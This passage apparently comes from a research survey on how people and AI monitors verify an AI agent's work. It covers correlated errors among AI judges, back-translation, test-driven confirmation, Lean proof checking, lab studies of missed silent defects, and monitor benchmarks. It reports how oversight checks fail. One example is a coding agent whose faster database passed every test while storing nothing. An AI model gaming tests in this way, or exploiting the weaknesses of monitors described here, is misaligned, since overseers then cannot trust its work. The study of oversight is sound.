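If two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of two-option questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, they exceed that figure by 9 points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5.

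| | Independent mistakes | Similarity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second model agrees when the first is right | 90% | 95% |
| Second model agrees when the first is wrong | 10% | 55% |
| Likelihood ratio of its agreement | 9 | 1.7 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 99% | 94% |

In both columns the second model is right 90 per cent of the time, so its accuracy alone does not show how much its confirmation is worth.

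Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 per cent against 51). The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, but they did not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

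*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple explanation, which is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer. Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth as

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

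Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

A more expensive judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and found that the two kinds' errors were correlated, even at each vendor's higher tier. Some of those errors may reflect unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters.

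A model from another family may be a better choice. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), models of the same size from different families were best at flagging each other's wrong answers to exam questions, and a stronger checker had no clear advantage. Stronger checkers did better on trivia questions, which depend more on knowing particular facts. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent but did not help panels of identical judges. The solvent maker would do well to pick a checker from a different developer and have it read the regulation before it sees her agent's answer, but she should not treat its agreement as an independent expert opinion.

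### How far the results extend

None of these studies used today's strongest models, and only two of them had human judges.

| Study | What varied | Judges | Strongest adviser or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Adviser | AI; people with the strongest advisers only | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Judge, and debater in a separate test | AI | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Both | AI | GPT-4o |
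| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Both, in five pairs | AI | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Judge | AI and people | Claude Opus 4.5 |

Of the curves discussed here, only Engels and colleagues' give a success rate for a stated capability gap, and they come from models available in early 2025. The systems being overseen were also trying to win, whereas the solvent maker's agent may only have misread a clause, so the rates may not apply to her case.

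The comparisons with human judges do not show how results change as the capability gap widens, because the advisers each group faced were all about equally capable. None of these studies varies the gap while a person confirms an agent's reading in conversation.

### An experiment that would measure it

Such an experiment needs newly written regulations, or other material that no model has seen in training, and experts who agree on what the material says. The operators could be laypeople, people with some legal training and regulatory specialists, and the agents could be three models that differ widely in ability. Everyone would have the full text and plenty of time, so that the groups differed in skill rather than access. The gap would be the difference between the agent's and the operator's scores when each works alone to answer questions about the text.

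Each operator would give the agent a task and talk to it freely. The agent would then state its reading of the material and its guess about what the operator wants, and ask her to confirm each separately. She could answer yes, no or "I can't tell". The researchers would deliberately make some of the guesses wrong, then count how often she says yes to right and wrong readings and to right and wrong guesses.

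The agent's guesses about what operators want serve as a comparison. If operators accept more wrong readings as the gap widens but still correct wrong guesses, they have lost the ability to judge the material. If they stop correcting both kinds of error, they are probably just deferring to a more impressive agent.

The wrong readings should be the agents' own mistakes, since Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that these are harder to catch than assigned ones. The share of wrong readings that operators see should also be the same at every capability gap, perhaps one in four. Otherwise, operators with a weak agent would see more errors and become more suspicious. The researchers could then combine the measured ratio with each agent's real error rate.

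*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives a rough idea of the effect size to expect. On questions where an AI model had low confidence, people who saw its two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.26. If operators behaved like this, a study with 1,200 right and 400 wrong readings at one gap would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.16 to 1.37. A hundred operators reviewing 16 readings each would supply that many judgements, but the study would need more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

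Collecting the mistakes would be harder. If an agent misreads one clause in 50, it has to produce about 20,000 readings to yield 400 errors, and experts have to find them. This work increases as the agent improves, and where the capability gap is widest, the experts may begin to miss the same errors as the operators.

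## Checks that bypass the operator's reading: back-translation, tests and formal proof

A doctor who gives a patient instructions in a language the doctor does not speak can have them translated back into one the doctor does. A company can run software that none of its staff has read on examples, and mathematicians can have a computer check a proof that is too long for one person to check. The solvent maker could try versions of these checks on her agent's reading of the regulation, but each leaves something that she or somebody else still has to understand.

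### Translations the sender cannot read

A doctor who can't read Chinese knows what she meant by her instructions to a patient, but not whether a Chinese translation conveys it. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions, each with Google Translate's Chinese version, and decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and had rated the harm each could do.

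The physicians first decided without help. Then 30 received a *quality estimate*, a software model's rating of whether a translation keeps all, most or only some of the meaning. The other 35 received a *back-translation*, which Google Translate produced by turning its own Chinese text back into English.

The quality estimates led to better decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues used a score that rewards confident right decisions and penalises confident wrong ones, with a maximum of 100. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 in the group with quality estimates and hardly changed in the back-translation group (7.9 and 8.6). But back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. The table shows how many physicians made the right decision about seven of the sentences.

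| What the English sentence told the patient | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, with a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response made you faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
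| Do not drink or drive while taking this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

On the first six sentences, an average of 13 per cent of the physicians with a back-translation would have given the patient the harmful text, compared with 54 per cent of those with a quality estimate. Neither aid helped much with the warning about ibuprofen.

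Developers train quality estimators to score translations in general, not to predict harm to a patient. This estimator gave its top label to 10 of the 15 adequate translations and 4 of the 13 inadequate ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Two of the nine translations that could do moderate or worse harm got the top label. Even so, physicians rated their confidence in using the quality estimates at work at 2.6 out of 5, while those who had seen back-translations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at only 1.6.

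A back-translation tests whether a text keeps its meaning when it is translated and then translated back. The person who uses it must understand the original well enough to spot a difference that matters. It can also mislead her, because the second translation may add an error that was not in the Chinese or happen to correct one that was.

### Comparing answers instead of whole texts

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other aids. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each read 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Half of the translations were safe. The makers of the dataset had created the errors by altering correct translations.

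Participants decided once without help and again with one of four aids. One group saw suspect words highlighted in the Spanish, another read a short assessment by a language model, a third got a back-translation, and a fourth got a table of questions and answers. To make the table, a language model wrote questions about the English original and answered each one twice, first from the original and then from the back-translation. The table used different colours for matching and differing answers.

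| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The question table did significantly better than the highlights and the written assessment, but not significantly better than back-translation. The highlights marked words that participants couldn't read. The written assessment led more people to abandon right decisions than any other aid did, yet participants found it as helpful as the question table. In every group except the one with written assessments, people were better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

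A question table tests only the points its questions cover, and this one averaged fewer than three questions per sentence. The user no longer has to compare whole passages, but she must judge whether a difference between two answers matters.

These aids work because the user understands the original. The solvent maker, by contrast, understands the agent's plain summary but not the regulation behind it, much like the Spanish-speaking neighbour who receives the message. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation would not suit such a reader, and that a question table for her would need a version of the original in her own language.

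Back-translation would suit texts the agent writes on her behalf. Suppose it drafts a registration form in legal language from what she has told it. A second model that has not seen her instructions could explain in plain English what the form commits her to, and she could compare the explanation with what she meant. This would show whether the agent had correctly recorded her wishes and the facts about her firm, but not whether it had chosen the right form.

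A question table could be a better check on the agent's reading. A second model could answer the same questions from the regulation and from the agent's summary, and the owner would look only for answers that differ. The question "Does the exemption exclude any products?" might well reveal the clause on page 612. But someone has to think of the question, and the second model may misread the regulation in the same way as the agent.

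### Confirming examples instead of prose

People who use AI to write programs often accept code with subtle bugs, because these are easy to miss even for someone who can read the code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that asks the user to confirm or reject examples of what the program should do. In the paper's illustration, a programmer wants a function that recognises lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The programmer wanted exactly two groups of letters and answers no, so TiCoder discards every candidate program that accepts this text.

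TiCoder has a language model write the candidate programs and the tests, then runs each test on each candidate. It asks first about the test that divides the candidates most evenly, using the score

number of candidates in the smaller group ÷ number in the larger group.

If two of five candidates pass a test and three fail it, the score is 2 ÷ 3. TiCoder can then discard at least two programs, whatever the user answers.

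Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, and each task offered five suggested programs, four of which had bugs. Without any questions about examples, participants got 40 per cent of the tasks right. This rose to 84 per cent when they first judged whether two proposed results were right, and to 64 per cent when they supplied the two results themselves. Only the first gain was statistically significant. Both versions reduced the mental effort participants reported, and neither took significantly longer.

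Agreeing with a proposed result may not show that a person would have supplied the same one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer agreed with it. When participants had to supply the answer, half of them gave 3. Some of those who agreed with 0 would probably have answered 3 on their own. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not always have caught the mistake if the system had proposed 3. In another task, everyone rejected both proposed results, which were wrong, but those mistakes were easier to see. For example, one result accepted "Hello_world" despite its capital letter.

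If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. A larger test replaced people with a simulated user that was never wrong. GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, solved 69.8 per cent of short problems on its first suggestion before any questions, 80.7 per cent after one question and 83.1 per cent after five. The researchers treat such figures as an upper limit for real users.

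This kind of confirmation tests the program's behaviour on particular inputs. The user can answer without following the code, but she must know what should happen in each case, including unusual ones. The scoring rule also gives 0 to any test on which all the candidates agree, so if they all share a mistake, the question that would reveal it goes to the bottom of the list.

The solvent maker could answer many questions of this type about her wishes, such as whether the agent should delay a shipment when a form is late, but not about whether the exemption covers a 200-litre drum. She could more easily test her agent's reading against cases whose outcomes are on record. If the reading implies that a neighbouring firm needed no registration, and she knows that the regulator fined that firm for not having one, she has a reason to doubt it without having read any of the material herself.

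### A database that stored nothing

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and uses the name to retrieve it. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one during the test.

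Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. In this case, nobody had written that the database must keep whatever a user gives it. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. Here the test values were predictable, but real ones are not. Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other.

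There is also an *evaluation gap*, which arises when a program passes even though it breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions. A formal proof can close this gap by covering every case that the assumptions allow, but it does not address the other two. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that those two are closed in a changing world, and that adding AI reviewers does not remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

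The missing requirement was something the operator wanted, but asking her to confirm the plan would probably not have helped, because a wish this obvious does not come to mind. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to state it either. Anyone could have found the fault without reading code, by saving a few random words and then trying to retrieve them.

Such a test has to use the real product. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3 per cent of all failed runs, the coding agent had either left out a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a stand-in instead. For example, an internal routine could pass the agent's own test while the live service still used the old code. An operator who is told that "all tests pass" also needs to know what the agent tested.

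People often recognise unacceptable behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who realises only after an agent has paid a large refund that such refunds need human approval. They propose limiting the damage that new software can do, watching it in use and revising the requirements and tests when people reject the result. This works for refunds, where mistakes show up early and the first one may be affordable. The solvent maker would learn of a mistake from an inspector, perhaps years later, so she would do better to ask the regulator in writing before she sells anything.

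### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematicians can have a computer check every case and every step of a proof. In the programming language Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs with nothing left implicit. A core program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. If the kernel works correctly, nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem follows.

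The largest example concerns the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The theorem states that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines.

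The work exposed many problems in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and conditions an author forgot to state, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report finding an issue in a published argument for this theorem and proving the theorem another way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says more bluntly that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

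A proof checker can catch reasoning errors that expert readers missed. For an operator, this would be much more reliable than her own confirmation. But it checks a proof against written definitions, and it cannot determine whether those definitions express what their author meant.

### Whether the formal theorem is the intended one

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it.

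A formal statement that claims too little is more dangerous than one that claims too much, because the search for a proof tends to expose only the second mistake. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library in which the term "IsPrime" means a prime number greater than 3. One can then correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who takes the term to mean any prime will wrongly believe that this also holds for 2 and 3.

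This makes the wording of the final theorem crucial, and how hard it is to check depends on the subject. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and running the check for the Xena post took a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. But Guu notes that one can inspect the theorem's statement quickly, because it involves only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. According to the Xena post, it depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully.

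Xena considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the theorem's list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. That argument does not cover definitions that are too broad. If one of the families on the list included too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and weaker than mathematicians think.

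The reader of a checked theorem has to review 5,600 lines instead of 43.1 million, but the review still takes a specialist.

### Whether the checked proof is the written one

Readers usually see a proof in ordinary language and hear that a formal version exists. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the two can differ. They gave ChatGPT a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a false proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the written argument was wrong.

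Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean code proves the theorem, but it does not confirm every step in the paper.

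They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. A system could still translate most texts well. A limited audit of the Fermat proof is more reassuring. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare selected parts of the Lean code with the original papers and a second agent challenge its findings. Some intermediate results were narrower than in the papers or used different definitions, but the differences Asher investigated revealed no mathematical errors.

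These case studies show that unfaithful translation happens, but not how often. The closest thing to a rate is a count in the Xena post. OpenAI published a large set of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these (13 per cent), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it.

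A review of definitions can also go out of date. Guu's project joined Axiom's library to another that represented the same algebra differently, and the team had to prove the two versions matched. Later updates to either library may change a definition while everything still compiles. Guu calls the reuse of definitions that nobody has checked for meaning "semantic debt", and concludes that users will have to trust expert maintainers.

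### A formal version of the regulation

The solvent maker's agent could turn the regulation into formal rules, add the facts about her firm, and have a checker prove that the exemption follows. The proof would rule out mistakes in combining the rules, such as overlooking three provisions that together defeat the exemption. An opponent in a debate might be unable to find that combination. She would only have to confirm the facts about her firm.

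The rules would still be the agent's reading. If the agent misunderstood a clause, the formal rule would contain the same misunderstanding, and the checker would accept a proof based on it. Where the text is vague, as with "primarily local" customers, the agent would have to choose a precise meaning that the drafters never gave. A lawyer could review a few dozen such rules much faster than 900 pages and tell the owner which were doubtful.

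But the lawyer would also have to look for missing rules. If the agent had overlooked the clause on page 612, every rule on the list could be accurate and the proof valid, and the exemption would still not apply. To find that error, someone has to go through the regulation and check that the formal rules account for each clause.

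## Laboratory studies of people reviewing an agent's choices

Most operators have no lawyer or proof checker at hand and must rely on what the agent shows them, such as its steps, sources and assumptions. Several recent experiments have tested whether a better display helps people notice when an agent has chosen wrongly.

### When an explanation helps

In 2023 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations from AI systems often fail to improve people's decisions because an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. For example, if a program claims that a maze has a way out, a line drawn from the entrance to the exit lets anyone check this in seconds, but a description of the program's search method does not, however clear it is. Fok and Weld added that most decisions are hard to verify, whatever form the explanation takes.

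If the solvent maker's agent explains that it compared her firm with every condition of the exemption, she learns what it did but not whether it read the conditions correctly. If it also says it assumed she employs 40 people, she can check that assumption immediately.

### Programmers who missed silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each task came with written requirements, and the code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the checks fail in two, and had a *silent defect*, which the checks did not catch, in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples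 and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which there is a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had checked something. The table follows the 71 cases through the usual route to a fix.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
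| Examined a risk that mattered for the task | 40 |
| Obtained evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They missed the most defects early on, in 23 cases where they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five cases, they saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

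In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a gym member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, if she knew the total should be zero. Testing a cancelled charge would also have been sensible, but it would have missed the defect because the code handled cancelled charges correctly. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

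Programming skill made a difference. The last column of the next table gives an upper limit on the likelihood ratio of a yes, calculated by assuming that participants would hand over every correct program.

| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Silent defects fixed | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% | 1.2 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% | 1.6 |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% | 2.3 |

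The groups are small, but one would expect this pattern if confirmation becomes weaker evidence as the capability gap widens. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, and experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Confidence was therefore a poor warning sign of missed defects. A better one was how thoroughly people said they had checked, relative to their own ratings on other tasks. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they succeeded. Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

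Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Participants improved from 28 to 51 per cent after seeing the results of their first three solutions. They made extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

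The researchers planted the defects in short tasks and controlled what the agent produced, so the rates may not apply to ordinary programming. The participants' task was easier than the solvent maker's in one respect, because they could run the code and compare the result with a plainly written requirement. She has no similar way to test whether a regulation exempts her firm.

### Lists of steps, requirements and assumptions

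People who use agents for office work often get a *trace*, a record of the agent's steps with short summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research on traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

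In the first study, participants worked with the existing trace. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State, and the agent assumed that it did not. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other by happening to watch at the right moment.

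The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each design had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

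For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

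| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they did not find more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, entirely because people rejected fewer correct answers.

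The new display's effect on confidence is more worrying. People using the ordinary trace were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a cautious operator could have treated her doubt as a reason to look again. That difference disappeared with the new display. The averages for wrong answers come from only 11 judgements each, and a larger study might find a smaller effect.

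The ticks may partly explain this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made the display by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants could check the agent's claims by following the links or searching the web, but they often checked the parts that were easy to settle, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Several said they would make less effort in everyday use.

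### Showing the choices an agent did not make

Operators should find it easier to judge a choice that depends on their own circumstances. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the price against the website and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival, the group owes a surcharge because the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state. Checking the agent's source could not reveal the mistake because the price was correct for residents, but a note that non-residents pay more would have revealed it.

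The researchers, who include Weld, tested how seeing such alternatives affected 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Participants considered two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses based on experts' choices, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants stated their belief, saw results that they were told came from an AI system, and stated their belief again. For one question they saw only the analysis with the most extreme result in one direction. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side.

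To measure deference, the researchers used the *weight of advice*:

(belief afterwards − belief before) ÷ (result shown − belief before).

A person who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 gives that result a weight of 0.6. Seeing alternative analyses lowered the weight that participants gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on average, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. Participants who saw alternatives also spent 138 seconds longer on the material and rated the task 0.67 points more demanding on a nine-point scale. Seeing nine analyses had little advantage over seeing three.

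Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the variables or the statistical model. An operator who sees only one answer is therefore unlikely to think of alternatives to it.

This experiment shows that alternatives reduce deference, but not that they help people catch errors, because none of the nine analyses was the right one. The participants came from one university and the researchers' own contacts, and the method for stating their beliefs confused some of them. The researchers also removed extreme values without having planned to. In ordinary use, an agent would have to produce the alternatives itself and might leave out the correct one. People may also choose badly among them. One participant picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and the solvent maker might do the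 same with three readings of the exemption.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested Sidecar, a panel next to an agent's chat that points out the agent's choices while the agent is still working. The panel lists decisions that the user's prompt did not specify, such as the formula a party-planning site uses to calculate how many dishes the guests need, and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or small web tools, once with the panel and once without it.

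The table gives their median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |

Participants considered more alternatives, but this took more mental effort. They also noticed more unrequested choices, which is closest to what an operator needs to do when confirming, but the increase was small and could have been due to chance. But six people said in interviews that they had discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, in time to step in. Participants also spent less of the waiting time in other browser tabs (13 per cent compared with 35).

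One participant was a designer with no coding background. Sidecar flagged real gaps in an algorithm that her web tool used, but she dismissed them as irrelevant because she had left such matters to the agent. She wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font, which she could judge without the skill needed to assess the algorithm.

Pu and colleagues note that each person used the panel in one short session on an assigned task, and that five gave its novelty as a reason for their interest. The study also relied on people's own ratings of what they noticed, and did not count how many planted errors they caught.

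### AI monitors that select what to show

An agent can make hundreds of choices in a long task, and an operator cannot review them all. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second AI model can pick out the choices that matter and point to the evidence. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 software cases each. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged across two AI judges.

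| Part | What the monitor has to identify | Best score of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Important behaviour of a program that its written requirements leave open | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Changes that contradict the requirements but pass the existing tests | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | A decision in a real session to which the user later objected | 0.52 |

The best scores all came from monitors that used the paper's method for organising evidence, which groups the material by activity, keeps a link to each source and shows how the activities are connected. The method improved most results, but monitors that found the evidence did not always interpret it correctly. On SilentSwap, the method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67, while the model's score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

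These scores may overstate how useful a monitor would be in practice. The instructions said that every FeedbackTrace case contained a decision worth raising, and they asked for exactly five changes in each SilentSwap case. The main test therefore does not show how often a monitor would raise needless alarms, which would use up the attention it is meant to save.

FeedbackTrace also leaves out any misreading by the agent that the user never noticed, because its answer key consists of decisions users objected to. SilentSwap avoids this problem because the researchers planted the changes themselves.

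Sun and colleagues also connected their method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for five research tasks. In one, the plan did not say whether to prioritize accuracy or recall, the share of relevant cases a model finds. The agent asked, and the user chose accuracy. In another, examples from a model's test data had entered its training data and produced an apparent improvement. The agent disclosed this and kept the earlier version. A user could settle the first issue by stating a preference, but could not judge the second without knowing why such a leak invalidates a score. The five cases show that monitoring can reveal hidden issues, but the researchers did not test whether users made better decisions.

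### What a display can reveal

These studies mostly support Fok and Weld's theory. Showing people a reasonable-looking process did not help them recognise wrong answers, but revealing a hidden choice was useful when they could compare it with what they wanted or knew.

The results also suggest that even when the right evidence is available, verification requires a person to look for it and interpret it correctly. Many of the programmers failed to do this.

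The theory needs a way to measure how verifiable an explanation is before anyone uses it. Otherwise, one could say after any failure that the explanation must have been unverifiable. Microsoft Research's final display linked its claims to evidence and looked easy to verify, yet people accepted as many wrong answers with it as without it.

For the solvent maker, the value of a better display depends on the error:

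| What the agent did | What could expose it | Whether the owner could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed that she sells only within her own state | A list of assumptions | Yes, from her own knowledge |
| Supported its answer with a quotation that is not in the regulation | A link to the page | Yes, by looking |
| Estimated a limit that it could not find | A label marking the figure as an estimate | Yes, though she would not learn the true limit |
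| Overlooked the clause on page 612 | A separate search of the whole text | Only if the search finds the clause and she understands it |
| Misread "primarily local" in a plausible way | An expert's opinion | No |

A good display could show the first three errors with little effort, so designers have reason to build one. The overlooked clause is harder to show because the agent cannot list a clause it missed.

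In the last case, even a complete and accurate display that quoted the phrase and set the agent's interpretation beside the opposite one would give the owner no basis for choosing between them. She would be better off with a note that the exemption depends on a disputed phrase and that she should ask a lawyer or the regulator. But the agent or a monitor has to recognise that the phrase is open to dispute, and an agent confident in its misreading will not add the note.

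## Approval and refusal in deployed systems

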